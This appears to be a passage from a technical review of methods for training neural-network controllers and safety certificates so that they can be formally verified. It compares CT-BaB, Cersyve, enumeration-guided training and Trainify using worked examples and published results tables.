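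For each region, the verifier computes an upper bound ḡ on g, and ḡ ≤ 0 proves the specification there. The calculation covers the controller, the equations of motion and V together. Shi and colleagues use linear bound propagation for most of it and plain intervals for the networks' hidden layers. The intervals take less computation and may make the loss easier to minimise. ḡ has a gradient with respect to the weights of both the controller and V.

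### The loss, and how a network could satisfy it vacuously

The training loss is

L = mean of relu(ḡ + ε) + λ · max of relu(g(x̂) + ε) + L_size,

where the mean and the maximum run over regions, and x̂ is the worst point that a search finds in a region.

The first term is a hinge that is zero when the bound is below −ε and rises linearly with the bound above that. The later experiments set the margin ε to 0.0001. Splitting a region inflates ART's sum but not this term, which is a mean. However, a region split into a thousand pieces during training still contributes a thousand entries to the mean.

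The second term penalizes concrete violations. In each region, a search takes ten steps in the direction that increases g, each a quarter of the region's size. Shi and colleagues reason that removing violations is easier than proving that none exist, so this term should bring training more quickly to a network with few counterexamples. Some regions of such a network may still be impossible to prove with the training bounds, but a stronger verifier may be able to prove them later. The term's weight λ is 0.0001. Each region's bound has a weight of 1/30,000 because a batch contains 30,000 regions, so the worst point in the batch counts about as much as three regions.

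With only the first two terms, training can satisfy the specification by shrinking the region where it constrains the controller. If training raised c to 100 in the example, V would be below 1 only within 0.01 of the target. In the other 99.5% of the box, the first entry of g would be zero or negative, so the specification would hold vacuously, whatever the controller did. A verifier could soundly prove the specification on the entire box, but the proof would be almost useless. This can't happen with ART's aircraft rules because their input conditions are fixed, whereas here the trainable function V determines where the condition applies.

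The L_size term counteracts this. At each step, CT-BaB draws 30,000 random states from the box and counts those with V below ρ. While their share is below a chosen target, the loss includes 0.1 times the mean of relu(V(x) − ρ + ε) over the sample, which lowers V and enlarges the claimed region. (The printed formula adds ρ − ε instead of subtracting it, which would penalise every sampled state. The accompanying text describes a penalty only where V exceeds ρ − ε.)

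The target share is the only setting that Shi and colleagues tune for each system. They make it as large as they can while training still works. It is between 0.6 and 0.9 for the pendulum and path-tracking systems and 0.1 for all others.

Training might also reduce one violation by steering the system out of the box, if V happens to be small just outside it. In the 2024 version, Shi and colleagues prevent this by treating V as at least ρ + ε at every next state outside the box.

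### Choosing where to cut

A bound over the whole state space would be far too loose, so CT-BaB first divides each dimension into equal segments, forming a grid of regions that serve as the training data. Shi and colleagues set the maximum segment length so that the grid fills one or two batches. The method needs no labelled examples or existing controller to imitate, because g defines the task.

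CT-BaB begins splitting regions after 100 training steps. In every batch, it cuts each unproved region (one with a positive bound) in half and replaces it in the dataset with the two halves. ART, by contrast, splits only a fixed number of the worst regions per iteration.

CT-BaB tries splitting a region in half along each dimension, computes the loss of both halves, and keeps the split with the lowest combined loss. With six input dimensions, this takes twelve loss evaluations per region, which a graphics processor can run in parallel.

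ART's score, slope times width, takes only one gradient calculation. The two rules pick the same dimension if the bound changes linearly with both ends of the interval. Halving a dimension lowers the upper end of its interval in one half and raises the lower end in the other, so in the linear case the combined reduction in the bound is half the width times the sum of the two slopes' sizes. The rules can disagree when a cut proves one half, because the hinge doesn't count reductions below zero.

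The gradient score can choose the wrong input to cut, as it does for g = 3x + relu(y) − y − 3.6 with x and y each between 0 and 1. The true maximum of g is −0.6, so the specification holds, but interval propagation gives a bound of 3 + 1 − 3.6 = 0.4, which is too high to prove it. The absolute slopes add up to 3 for x and 2 for y, so the gradient score chooses x. Cutting x gives bounds of −1.1 and 0.4, which leaves one half with the original bound. Cutting y gives −0.1 on both halves and completes the proof. Trying both cuts and comparing their combined hinge losses leads to the y cut, because the loss is zero for y and about 0.4 for x.

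### How many regions training creates

Shi and colleagues test nine systems, including the pendulum and path-tracking tasks, a pole balanced on a cart, a planar model of an aircraft taking off and landing vertically, and a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane. In the "output" versions, the controller doesn't receive the full state. A second network estimates it from sensor readings, and the estimation errors become extra inputs for the verifier. The controllers are small, with eight units in each hidden layer.

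| System | Inputs | Regions at end | Unproved at end | Training time | Region of attraction* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 68,686 | under 0.001% | 1.7 min | 88% |
| Pendulum, weak motor | 2 | 2.3 million | 0.09% | 11 min | 79% |
| Pendulum, output | 4 | 3.4 million | 0.3% | 12 min | 52% |
| Path tracking, strong steering | 2 | 0.6 million | 1.6% | 3.3 min | 58% |
| Path tracking, weak steering | 2 | 1.3 million | 0.4% | 15 min | 39% |
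| Cart and pole | 4 | 3.8 million | 0.05% | 49 min | 8% |
| Vertical take-off | 6 | 19.0 million | 4.4% | 1 h | 0.9% |
| Quadrotor | 6 | 29.0 million | 4.4% | 1.5 h | 1.0% |
| Quadrotor, output | 8 | 20.4 million | 6.0% | 2 h | 0.1% |

*Share of the box's volume, calculated from the published volumes and box limits.

Every run started with between 12,480 and 58,080 regions, so the quadrotor's dataset grew more than 600-fold. Limiting the pendulum's motor to about an eighth of its strength raised the final number of regions from 69,000 to 2.3 million, even though the number of inputs stayed the same. Each time covers one training run and excludes the search for the best target share.

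The unproved percentages count regions. The unproved share by volume is probably lower, because training keeps splitting unproved regions into smaller ones. On the quadrotor, the unproved 4.4% is about 1.3 million regions. The training bounds alone did not give a complete proof in any of these runs, but α,β-CROWN then split the remaining regions further and proved the full specification for all nine systems.

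The last column shows how much of each box the settling guarantee covers. For the quadrotor, about 99% of the volume meets the specification because V is at least ρ there, and the proof doesn't cover the controller's behavior from those states. By these figures, the guaranteed region also falls well short of the 10% target, so L_size probably never switched off. However, the percentage depends on how large a box the researchers chose, and a region that fills 1% of a six-dimensional box can still extend far along each axis. An ellipsoid half as wide as the box in every direction would fill only about 0.13% of it.

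Most of the cuts fall near the target. Shi and colleagues plotted the region centres for the 2024 version and found them concentrated where at least one state variable is close to its target value. They attribute this to the small values of V there. The one-number example helps explain why. Near the target with c = 1.2, the decrease condition requires 0.6x ≤ 1.08x. If interval propagation bounds the two terms separately on a region from a to b, the proof needs 0.6b ≤ 1.08a, so b can be at most 1.8 times a. Regions must therefore narrow in proportion to their distance from the target, and a region that touches 0 never passes. Linear bounds keep the two terms together and prove this simple case at once, but the real systems are nonlinear, and the intervals in the hidden layers still make the bounds somewhat loose.

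The evidence for this pattern is weaker for the quadrotor than for the two-input systems because, with six variables, about 47% of uniformly random states have at least one variable within a tenth of the distance from its target to its limit.

### What the dynamic splits contribute

The ART experiments did not include a run that kept many regions fixed throughout training. Shi and colleagues include such a run for the quadrotor in their 2024 version. They also test a simpler splitting rule that always cuts a region across its widest dimension.

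| Splitting method | Regions at end | Proved, all regions | Proved, without exempt regions* | Full proof | Volume where V < ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT-BaB | 34.1 million | 88.18% | 86.95% | Yes | 54.39 |
| Fixed fine grid | 64.9 million | 99.95% | 38.29% | No | 0.08 |
| Widest dimension | 20.5 million | 90.05% | 55.62% | No | 0.0095 |

*Leaves out regions that the bounds place entirely outside the claimed region of attraction.

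The fixed grid had the highest share of all regions proved, but its run drifted towards the vacuous solution, and its claimed region of attraction was about 700 times smaller than CT-BaB's. The two percentages in its row imply that only about one region in 1,200 was not exempt, and most of those remained unproved. In the CT-BaB run, about nine regions in ten were not exempt, because the cuts had concentrated in the region of attraction, which fills little of the box. When the researchers gave L_size more weight in the two weaker runs, training did not converge and a search still found many counterexamples.

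The fixed grid had almost twice as many regions as CT-BaB, so a shortage of regions does not explain its failure. It may have failed because training used each region too rarely. With 30,000 regions per batch, one pass over the grid's 65 million regions takes about 2,160 steps, whereas one pass over CT-BaB's initial dataset takes two steps. Starting with a coarse grid and refining it uniformly would separate the benefit of starting with few regions from the benefit of choosing where to split them.

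The widest-dimension rule is also a weak baseline, because it compares widths in metres, radians and metres per second without accounting for how strongly the bound depends on each dimension. The results show that the choice of dimension matters. Neither version tests trial cuts against ART's gradient score, so the results don't show that trial cuts are better. All three runs use the same system, and the 2026 version doesn't repeat them with its revised settings.

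### Proofs that later updates break

Ordinary branch and bound can permanently set aside the regions it has proved. Shi and colleagues point out that during training, later weight updates can break those proofs. CT-BaB therefore keeps proved regions in the dataset and recomputes their bounds when they next appear in a batch.

The loss does little to prevent such breaks, because proved regions normally contribute no gradient, as in ART. The margin gives some protection outside the region of attraction, since a bound below −ε has to rise by more than ε before the proof fails. It gives no protection inside the region of attraction, because both entries in the minimum are at least 0 there, so g can't fall below 0 and the hinge can't fall below ε, however well the controller works. Once the bounds show that V falls fast enough and the next state stays in the box, the inner ReLU has zero gradient.

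L_size can itself break proofs. In the one-number example with c = 1.2, the states between 0.85 and 0.95 are exempt from the decrease condition because V is above 1 there. If L_size lowers c to 1 to enlarge the region of attraction, these states lose their exemption and the condition fails, with g equal to 0.04 at 0.9.

On the quadrotor's final dataset, a region whose proof has broken may not come up again for almost 970 steps, the length of one pass. When it does, CT-BaB splits the region because its bound is positive, and has no step for merging the halves if a later update restores the proof. The final number of regions therefore reflects temporary failures during training as well as the difficulty of verifying the finished network.

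### Passing the regions to the final verifier

After training, α,β-CROWN attempts the complete proof with the weights fixed. By default, it would start from the undivided box and might make quite different cuts. Shi and colleagues modified it to load the final training regions instead. It computes a bound for each region with the final weights and splits only the regions that remain unproved. It does not use training's record of which regions were proved, so an outdated record cannot make the result unsound. The loaded regions must cover the entire box, and they do because the initial grid covers it and every cut keeps both halves.

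Loading the training regions reduced verification time for every system, from 68 to 2.7 seconds for the cart and pole and from 144 to 49 seconds for the quadrotor. For the quadrotor with eight inputs, α,β-CROWN took 0.8 hours with the training regions but had not finished after 12 hours when it started from the whole box. Controllers from other methods come without a list of regions, so a comparison of verification times partly measures the benefit of having one.

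The share of regions left unproved after training poorly predicts how much work remains. Training left 4.4% unproved for the six-input quadrotor and 6.0% for the eight-input one, which is between 1.2 and 1.3 million regions each. α,β-CROWN then had to examine 154 million parts to finish the first proof and 2.7 billion to finish the second.

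## Training on counterexamples and leaving the proof to the end

CT-BaB computes bounds over millions of regions while it trains. Other methods train on counterexamples without computing bounds, and call the verifier only when a search finds no more counterexamples.

When a network trains on counterexamples, every training point is a real violation, so a network that already meets its specification keeps its weights, unlike the network in the one-weight example, which was trained on a loose bound. An update takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step. The verifier doesn't have to supply a gradient, so engineers can use any sound verifier, including one whose calculations can't be differentiated. Soundness depends only on the last check, in which the verifier examines the final weights over the whole region, so missed violations or crude updates during training can't make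 the proof unsound.

The main doubt is whether single points tell the trainer enough, given that Lin and colleagues had little success with them.

### Search, update and verification

Researchers call the procedure counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. It repeats three steps.

1. Search for inputs on which the current network violates the specification.
2. Change the weights to reduce the violation on those inputs, then search again.
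3. When the search finds nothing, run the verifier. If it proves the specification, stop. If it returns a counterexample, add that to the training points and go back to step 2.

Let g be a violation function like CT-BaB's, at most 0 wherever the specification holds. For counterexamples x₁ to xₙ, a pointwise hinge loss is

L = (1/n) · sum of relu(g(xᵢ) + ε).

A point contributes to the loss until g falls to −ε there, where ε is a small margin. The main term in CT-BaB's loss has the same form, but uses the bound ḡ over a region instead of the value at a point. The pointwise version is much easier to compute, but a loss of zero shows only that g is at most −ε at the n points, and the verifier has to check the rest. A failed run of the verifier may take a long time and yield only one counterexample, so the search should remove as many violations as possible before the verifier runs.

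### Certificates that a system stays safe

Several groups have applied this loop to Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method for finding the states from which a controlled system never violates a safety limit. Let h(x) be at most 0 when the state x is safe, and let f(x) be the next state under a fixed controller. The value function V(x) is the largest value h takes along the trajectory from x. If V(x) is at most 0, the system stays safe forever.

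The traditional way to compute V uses a grid of states, which grows exponentially with the number of state variables. A neural network can approximate V without a grid, but its errors may include unsafe states in the region where V is at most 0, so this claimed region needs a proof. The network doesn't have to equal the true value function. It only has to meet two conditions at every state x in the box:

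- if V(x) ≤ 0, then h(x) ≤ 0;
- if V(x) ≤ 0, then V(f(x)) ≤ 0.

The first condition ensures that every state in the claimed region is safe. The second ensures that the next state is also in the region, so every later state is safe too. Unlike a Lyapunov function, the certificate doesn't guarantee that the system settles anywhere.

The two conditions fit the hinge loss with

g(x) = min{ −V(x), max{ h(x), V(f(x)) } },

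which is positive when x lies inside the claimed region and at least one condition fails. (A violation exactly on the region's edge gives g = 0, and the margin ε takes care of it.)

In the earlier one-number system with the weak motor, a state x above 0.5 moves to 1.5x − 0.5, so x keeps growing if it starts above 1. Suppose that states within 1.5 of the target are safe. Let the network be V(x) = |x| − r, so the claimed region contains all states within r of the target.

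With r = 1.2, all claimed states are safe, but the second condition fails. From 1.17 the system moves to 1.255, which is outside the claimed region. Here g is 0.03, and lowering r by that amount removes 1.17 from the region. From 1.14 the system moves to 1.21, and g is only 0.01. Minimizing the hinge loss at this point makes the smaller repair, which raises r to 1.21. That brings the next state into the region, but the system leaves the region from there too. Training on a single point can therefore change the weights in the wrong direction.

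The counterexamples here lie between 1.133 and 1.2 and between −1.2 and −1.133. States between 1 and 1.133 also lead to danger, but only after more than one step, so they become counterexamples later, as the claimed region shrinks. Each band is (r − 1)/3 wide, so counterexamples become harder to find as training gets closer to a valid certificate. At r = 1.01, the two bands together fill about 0.17% of the box. With more state variables, the counterexamples can be far sparser.

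A stricter goal is to prove that the network is close to the true value function. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) repeatedly fine-tunes the network on counterexamples until two error terms provably stay below chosen limits over the whole domain. The method uses those limits to derive inner and outer approximations of the set of states in question. Its certification step also works on networks with arbitrary nonlinear activation functions in place of ReLUs.

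### Cersyve

*Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents Cersyve, a method designed to meet only the two conditions. It leaves the controller fixed and trains V in three stages.

The first stage fits V to random states, using the equation V(x) = max{h(x), V(f(x))}, which the true value function satisfies. It uses a discounted version of this equation so that training converges, but even an exact solution of that version gives too large a set of states. The network therefore usually starts the second stage with many counterexamples.

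The second stage searches for counterexamples in batches of 1,000. Starting from a random claimed state, the search follows the gradient that increases h(x) or V(f(x)) and shortens any step that would leave the claimed region. This plain version, a form of projected gradient descent (PGD), tends to get stuck near the edge of the region, where the counterexamples lie. The gradient of V(f(x)) there points almost straight out of the region, so the allowed steps become tiny. Cersyve turns each shortened step so that the search can continue along the edge.

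The update has a separate loss for each condition. The loss for unsafe states in the claimed region is the mean of −V(x), and minimizing it raises V at those states, which pushes them out of the region. The loss for states whose successor leaves the region is the mean of V(f(x)) − V(x), and minimizing it raises V at the current state and lowers it at the next. As printed, these losses have no hinge, so a stored point keeps affecting the weights after training has removed its violation, unless the program drops it.

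On their own, these losses tend to shrink the claimed region, sometimes to nothing. Yang, Hu and colleagues suggest that one reason is that the difference between the two values can fall while both rise. An empty region satisfies both conditions vacuously, so Cersyve adds a term that lowers V at safe states that are just outside the region and whose next state is inside it. Adding such a state to a valid region keeps the region valid. In the one-number example with r = 0.8, the states between 0.8 and 0.867 qualify, so the region can grow back towards 1. CT-BaB's L_size term also enlarges the claimed region, but it uses random states, some of which may not belong in the region.

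The table shows how much the search and the extra term affect results on four of the tasks. The feasible rate is the share of truly safe states that the certified region contains. Yang, Hu and colleagues estimate it from random states, and count a state as truly safe if the system starts there and violates no limit within 100 steps.

| Task | Fine-tuning time, plain search | Fine-tuning time, search along the edge | Feasible rate without extra term | Feasible rate with extra term |
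|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 55 s | 31 s | 85.6% | 96.2% |
| Unicycle | 3,964 s | 175 s | 67.1% | 91.1% |
| Cart Pole | 4,590 s | 83 s | 1.4% | 40.4% |
| Robot Arm | Failed* | 854 s | 0.0% | 40.3% |

*Reached the limit of 100,000 iterations.

The third stage verifies the certificate by mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), which looks for values that satisfy a set of linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. Each ReLU whose input can take either sign gets a variable that is 1 if the ReLU passes its input through and 0 if it outputs zero. The solver looks for a state with V(x) ≤ 0 and h(x) ≥ 0, or with V(x) ≤ 0 and V(f(x)) ≥ 0. If no such state exists, both conditions hold. If the solver finds one, Cersyve returns to the second stage. The state is a counterexample unless it lies exactly on a boundary.

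MILP can handle only piecewise linear functions. When a system's motion or limits are nonlinear, Yang, Hu and colleagues train additional networks to imitate them. The proof and any counterexamples then apply to the imitation, and the real system might behave correctly at a counterexample. Shi and colleagues avoid this mismatch by bounding the equations of motion directly.

The choice of verifier also affects how Cersyve trains. The solver may have to check every combination of active and inactive ReLUs that occurs in the box, so the first stage penalises the network when two neighbouring states activate different ReLUs. With this penalty, the final verification for the unicycle took 12 seconds instead of 2,598. For the cart and pole, training without it exceeded the two-hour limit. Any sound verifier can give the final proof, but the network may have to suit the verifier for the proof to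 finish in time.

Cersyve produced a verified certificate for each of the nine tasks in its own benchmark, which have between two and six state variables. Five tasks needed only one call to the verifier, while the robot arm needed 15. After about 10,000 iterations on the robot arm, the search found hardly any counterexamples, and most of those still used in training came from the verifier, which supplied them one at a time.

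In the 2024 version of the paper, Yang, Hu and colleagues list four ways the loop can fail: the search may keep finding counterexamples that training can't remove, it may miss counterexamples that the verifier then keeps finding, the verifier may run out of time, or the claimed region may vanish.

### Choosing points from likely regions

Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026), in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, focus on the violations that the search misses. A gradient search explores only the neighbourhood of its starting points, so it can find nothing while violations remain elsewhere. The program then calls the verifier too early, gets one more counterexample and starts another round. Their method identifies regions of the state space that probably contain violations and draws training points from them. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural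 Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023) had suggested a similar method for future work, which was to list a network's unsafe regions and retrain on them.

Finding the exact set of violating states is #P-hard, so it probably has no efficient algorithm. Clement and colleagues approximate the set with decision trees. A decision tree classifies a state by testing one variable at a time, such as whether the speed is above 2. Each path through the tree leads to a box, because every test result limits one variable. The program samples states, labels each by whether it violates either condition, and trains many trees on random resamples of this data. It keeps the boxes that the trees consistently classify as violating. In the one-number example with r = 1.2, a tree could learn the box from about 1.13 to 1.2.

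Each iteration then proceeds as follows.

1. In the first iteration, and at fixed intervals after that, build new boxes for the current network.
2. If there are too few stored points, draw new ones uniformly from the boxes.
3. If there are still too few, search close to states already known to violate a condition.
4. Test every point against the two conditions and discard those that the current network satisfies.
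5. If any points remain, use them to update V. If none remain for a set number of iterations in a row, call the MILP verifier.

If the verifier proves both conditions, the program returns the certificate. If it finds a counterexample, training resumes with that point added. If the result is inconclusive, training continues. A run that reaches its maximum number of iterations returns a network without a proof.

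The boxes determine only which points the trainer uses. Clement and colleagues describe this as region-level supervision, but the update uses individual states. They give no formula for the update's loss. The update doesn't use a bound over the box, and its gradient doesn't depend on the box's shape or size. Errors in the trees are therefore fairly harmless. A box that includes states without violations wastes some samples, which step 4 removes. In ART or CT-BaB, by contrast, a loose bound can change the weights.

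A violating region that the trees miss is a bigger problem. Clement and colleagues state that the boxes cover a chosen fraction of the violating volume with high confidence. But the trees learn from sampled states, so they can't mark a violating region so small that no sample falls in it. Near the end of training, when such regions are most likely, the method depends more on the nearby search and the verifier.

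The verifier gives the trainer only one state per failed proof. The boxes come from sampling, and there is no equivalent of CT-BaB's list of regions. Training doesn't use the parts of the state space where the solver had already ruled out a violation.

### Results on five tasks

Clement and colleagues compare their method with a baseline that follows Cersyve's pipeline and searches by projected gradient descent. Both use the same MILP verifier and a value network with two hidden layers of 32 ReLUs. Four of the five tasks come from Cersyve's benchmark: balancing a pendulum, steering a unicycle round an obstacle, balancing a pole on a cart, and moving a three-joint robot arm without hitting a wall. The fifth, RoboRacer, involves a 1:10-scale racing car, on which they also tested the finished certificate. Results are means over three random initialisations, and ± marks the standard deviation.

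| Task (state variables) | Search | Feasible rate | Verifier calls | Final verification | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum (2) | Gradient | 96.94 ± 0.15% | 1.0 | 4.2 s | 219 s |
| Pendulum (2) | Enumeration | 97.39 ± 0.35% | 1.0 | 2.6 s | 108 s |
| Unicycle (3) | Gradient | 94.26 ± 1.15% | 1.3 | 77.0 s | 5,793 s |
| Unicycle (3) | Enumeration | 94.59 ± 0.73% | 1.0 | 52.1 s | 1,287 s |
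| RoboRacer (4) | Gradient | None | – | – | Timeout |
| RoboRacer (4) | Enumeration | 61.62 ± 10.47% | 6.3 | 9.0 s | 1,729 s |
| Cart Pole (4) | Gradient | 45.94 ± 4.70% | 4.7 | 22.3 s | 8,326 s |
| Cart Pole (4) | Enumeration | 45.02 ± 4.81% | 2.0 | 5.1 s | 1,970 s |
| Robot Arm (6) | Gradient | 49.02 ± 8.29% | 9.0 | 47.0 s | 7,955 s |
| Robot Arm (6) | Enumeration | 69.87 ± 2.21% | 7.0 | 69.5 s | 1,732 s |

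The robot arm gives the best evidence for larger certified regions. Its feasible rate rose by almost 21 points, far more than the spread between runs. On RoboRacer, only enumeration produced a certificate. The gains on the pendulum and unicycle are less than half a point, which is weak evidence with three runs.

The Cart Pole result contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that certified regions grew on all tested benchmarks. Enumeration gave a slightly lower rate, 45.02% against 45.94%, though the difference is well within the spread. Clement and colleagues attribute this to using boxes aligned with the axes. The cart's nonlinear motion gives the violating set curved edges, which these boxes fit poorly, making many sampled points useless. They expect tilted boxes or polyhedra to work better but have not tested them. The pendulum and unicycle also move nonlinearly, so the explanation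 would have to depend on how strongly the edges curve or on the number of variables.

Enumeration never needed more verifier calls on average than gradient search. The robot arm's final proof took longer, perhaps because the certified region was larger. Total time fell on every task, by a factor of two to almost five where both methods succeeded.

The run times behind these averages vary widely. On the robot arm, the baseline's three runs have a mean of 7,955 seconds and a standard deviation of 10,340, so one run must have taken about 20,000 seconds or more, while the other two averaged about 2,000 or less. Those two were, on average, about as fast as enumeration's 1,732 seconds. For this task, the evidence suggests that enumeration avoids an occasional very slow run, but doesn't show that it speeds up a typical one. The slow run also lasted more than twice the stated limit of 150 minutes,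 which makes the timing data harder to interpret.

The strength of the baseline is also unclear. Clement and colleagues describe its search only as projected gradient descent and don't mention the search along the region's edge, which made Cersyve about 55 times faster on Cart Pole. For the four shared tasks, Yang, Hu and colleagues reported totals of between 35 and 859 seconds for fine-tuning and final verification, less than enumeration took on each. The two groups used different hardware and settings and may not have timed the same steps, so the totals aren't directly comparable. Clement and colleagues also tuned both methods for a high feasible rate and few verifier calls, not for speed. This tuning may explain why their baseline certified more of the robot arm's safe states than the original Cersyve, 49% against 40%. Enumeration certified 70%, well above both, so its advantage in region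 size on that task is better supported than its advantage in speed.

### Random points, another verifier and a larger network

To test whether the boxes matter, Clement and colleagues replaced them with uniform random sampling over the whole state space. The program still kept only violating states and used the same updates and verification schedule. On the pendulum, random sampling reached a proof after 1,934 iterations on average, with a feasible rate of 96.75%, and enumeration after 1,563, with a rate of 97.29%. On the robot arm, random sampling failed to produce a verified certificate within 5,000 iterations, while enumeration needed 2,129 and reached a feasible rate of 69.14%.

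The difference between the tasks would make sense if violations are easy to find by chance with two state variables and hard to find with six. But as described, the random version also lacks the search around known violations, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the trees. Random sampling combined with that search would be a more informative baseline. Counting iterations also leaves out the time needed to build the trees.

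Another test on the pendulum varied the verifier and the size of the value network. The table gives the mean number of iterations needed to reach a proof.

| Hidden layers | Search | MILP | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 32 | Gradient | 2,014 | 1,866 |
| 2 × 32 | Enumeration | 1,563 | 1,704 |
| 2 × 64 | Gradient | 965 | 906 |
| 2 × 64 | Enumeration | 496 | 609 |

Both verifiers worked with both kinds of search, which supports the claim that the training method doesn't depend on a particular verifier. Enumeration needed fewer iterations in all four comparisons, although with the smaller network and α,β-CROWN the difference of 162 iterations is much smaller than the standard deviations of 384 and 457. The larger network needed fewer iterations than the smaller one, and enumeration's feasible rate with MILP rose from 97.29% to 97.90%. However, the pendulum, with only two state variables,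 is the easiest of the five tasks, and nearly all of its safe states were already inside the certified region.

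## Training a controller on simplified states so that it is easier to verify

An ordinary network is hard to verify because it can give a different output at each of infinitely many states. Engineers can avoid this by dividing the state space into finitely many cells and giving the network only the cell that the system is in. A verifier can then check the cells one by one. *Learning on Abstract Domains* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proposed this for deep reinforcement learning, in which a training algorithm adjusts a network's weights to increase the total numerical reward its actions receive. *Trainify* (Jin, Tian and colleagues, 2022) then used failed proofs to decide which cells to split.

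### Cells in place of exact states

Each cell is a box with a lower and an upper limit for every state variable. In the Mountain Car task, a car has to drive out of a valley, and the state is the car's position and velocity. One cell might cover positions from 0 to 0.2 and velocities from 0 to 0.02. If the car is at position 0.19 with velocity 0.01, an ordinary network would receive those two numbers. With this method, a lookup step first finds the cell containing that state, and the network receives the cell's four limits: 0, 0.2, 0 and 0.02. The network needs twice as many inputs, but standard training algorithms otherwise need little change.

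Every state in the cell gives the network the same four inputs, so the network outputs the same action throughout the cell, whatever its weights. The verifier can find that action by running the network once instead of enclosing the network's outputs in a shape, which removes this source of spurious violations.

*Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, 2023) also uses counterexamples to refine groups of states, but to verify a network rather than to train it. In this setting, the network's decisions can cause spurious violations, which the method has to detect.

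### A finite model of the system

States in the same cell share an action but can lead to different next states. For each cell, the verifier computes a box that contains every possible next state, and draws an arrow to each cell the box overlaps. Suppose the action in the Mountain Car cell is a push of 0.001 to the right. The next position is p + v, and the next velocity is v + 0.001 − 0.0025·cos(3p). The next position therefore lies between 0 and 0.22, and the next velocity lies between about −0.0015 and 0.0189. This box overlaps four cells on a grid of cells this size.

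A model checker, a program that examines every path through such a diagram, can then test whether whole runs meet a specification. For example, a safety specification might require a pendulum's angle to always stay within limits, and a liveness specification might require the car to eventually reach the hilltop.

The diagram contains every real run, but it may also contain runs that no real state follows. For example, it can have arrows from cell A to cell B and from B to C even if no state in A goes on to C. Trainify therefore accepts only specifications about all runs. If every run in the diagram meets such a specification, so does every real one. A claim that some run reaches the hilltop would be unreliable, because the run that supports it might exist only in the diagram.

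The proof also requires each box to contain every possible next state. Jin, Tian and colleagues find the edges of the boxes with SciPy, a general numerical library. A numerical search can stop at a local optimum, so a box could miss some next states and the proof could be wrong.

### A cell that needs two actions

In the earlier one-number system, each step multiplies the state x by 1.5, and the controller subtracts a number u between −0.5 and 0.5. Suppose the system starts within 0.8 of the target and must always stay within 0.8 of it, and a single cell covers this whole range.

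From 0.8, the next state is 1.2 − u, so u must be at least 0.4. From −0.8, it is −1.2 − u, so u must be at most −0.4. The network can output only one action for the cell, so the proof fails no matter how the network is trained.

Splitting the cell at 0 lets the network output a different action for each half. If it subtracts 0.45 on [0, 0.8], the next states lie in [−0.45, 0.75]. If it adds 0.45 on [−0.8, 0], they lie in [−0.75, 0.45]. Both ranges are within the limits, so the specification holds. But the network still has to learn suitable actions. If it subtracts only 0.3 on [0, 0.8], the next states reach 0.9 and the proof fails, this time because of the weights.

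A proof can also fail when the controller works correctly. Suppose the network subtracts 0.5 on [0, 0.8], and a second specification requires every run that starts there to fall below 0 eventually. Every run does so, and the slowest, which starts at 0.8, moves through 0.7, 0.55 and 0.325 to −0.0125. However, the cell's next states fill [−0.5, 0.7], which overlaps the cell. The diagram therefore has an arrow from the cell back to itself, and the model checker reports a run that stays there forever. If the network keeps the same action, cutting the cell into sixteen equal parts removes the false alarm, because the next states from each part lie entirely below that part.

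### Trainify's loop

In the 2021 method, researchers chose the cell size by hand. Jin, Zhang and colleagues tried several sizes on CartPole, a pole-balancing task. With one of the finer grids, they could prove that the pole's angle stayed within 0.22 radians, but not within about 0.21. Trainify automates the search for a suitable grid.

1. Divide the state space into coarse cells of equal size.
2. Train the network with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, giving it cells as inputs.
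3. Build the diagram and check every specification. If all of them hold, stop.
4. Otherwise, take the cells in which the model checker found a violation, split them, and return to step 2.

In Trainify, a failed proof changes the network's inputs without adding a term to the loss or changing the reward. Splitting a region lets the network act differently on the two sides of the cut, whereas in ART and CT-BaB it tightens a bound in the loss. Trainify's training therefore discourages a violation, such as exceeding a safety limit, only if it lowers the reward. In Mountain Car, the reward is −1 for every step until the car reaches the hilltop, so maximising it also promotes the liveness specification.

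Trainify splits a cell without checking whether the counterexample is real. The counterexample starts in a cell with infinitely many states, and it is hard to determine whether any of them leads to the violation. Jin, Tian and colleagues accept the extra rounds of training and verification, and argue that finer cells also improve performance. But Trainify responds with the same split whether the cell was too coarse, the network chose a bad action or the counterexample was not real.

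Halving a cell along each of n variables produces 2ⁿ pieces, so Trainify cuts only along variables that appear in the specification. The requirement to reach the hilltop involves only position, so Trainify cuts the Mountain Car cell at position 0.1 and leaves its velocity range whole. This limits the number of cells, but it can leave the important variable uncut. If a cell includes both leftward and rightward motion, and the correct action depends on the direction, cutting along position will never separate the two cases.

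### Results on six tasks

Jin, Tian and colleagues compared Trainify with conventional training on six tasks: Mountain Car, CartPole, swinging up a pendulum, steering two small nonlinear systems (B1 and B2) to a target region, and stabilising Tora, a cart on a spring with a rotating arm inside. They checked the conventional networks with Verisig 2.0, a verifier that computes a set containing every state a controlled system can reach. Where the table gives two values, the first is for a smaller network and the second for a larger one.

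| Task | Specification | Trainify's verification time* | Verisig 2.0 on conventional networks | Violations by conventional networks in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Reaches the hilltop | 26.8 s; 29.1 s | Proved in 45.5 s; 3,709 s | 0; 0 |
| Mountain Car | Moves faster than 0.02 near position 0.2 | 5.9 s; 7.1 s | Not supported | 0; 0 |
| Pendulum | Angle stays within 90° | 1.2 s | Not supported | 0 |
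| CartPole | Cart and pole stay within limits for a set number of steps | 3,266 s | Not supported | 12 |
| B1 | Reaches the target | 89 s; 66 s | Proved in 4.6 s; 28.2 s | 0; 0 |
| B1 | Stays in the safe region | 5.3 s; 3.8 s | Proved in 4.6 s; 28.2 s | 0; 0 |
| B2 | Reaches the target | 1.2 s; 1.3 s | Undecided after 4.8 s; 55.3 s | 27; 23 |
| B2 | Stays safe until it reaches the target | 1.3 s; 1.7 s | Not supported | 0; 0 |
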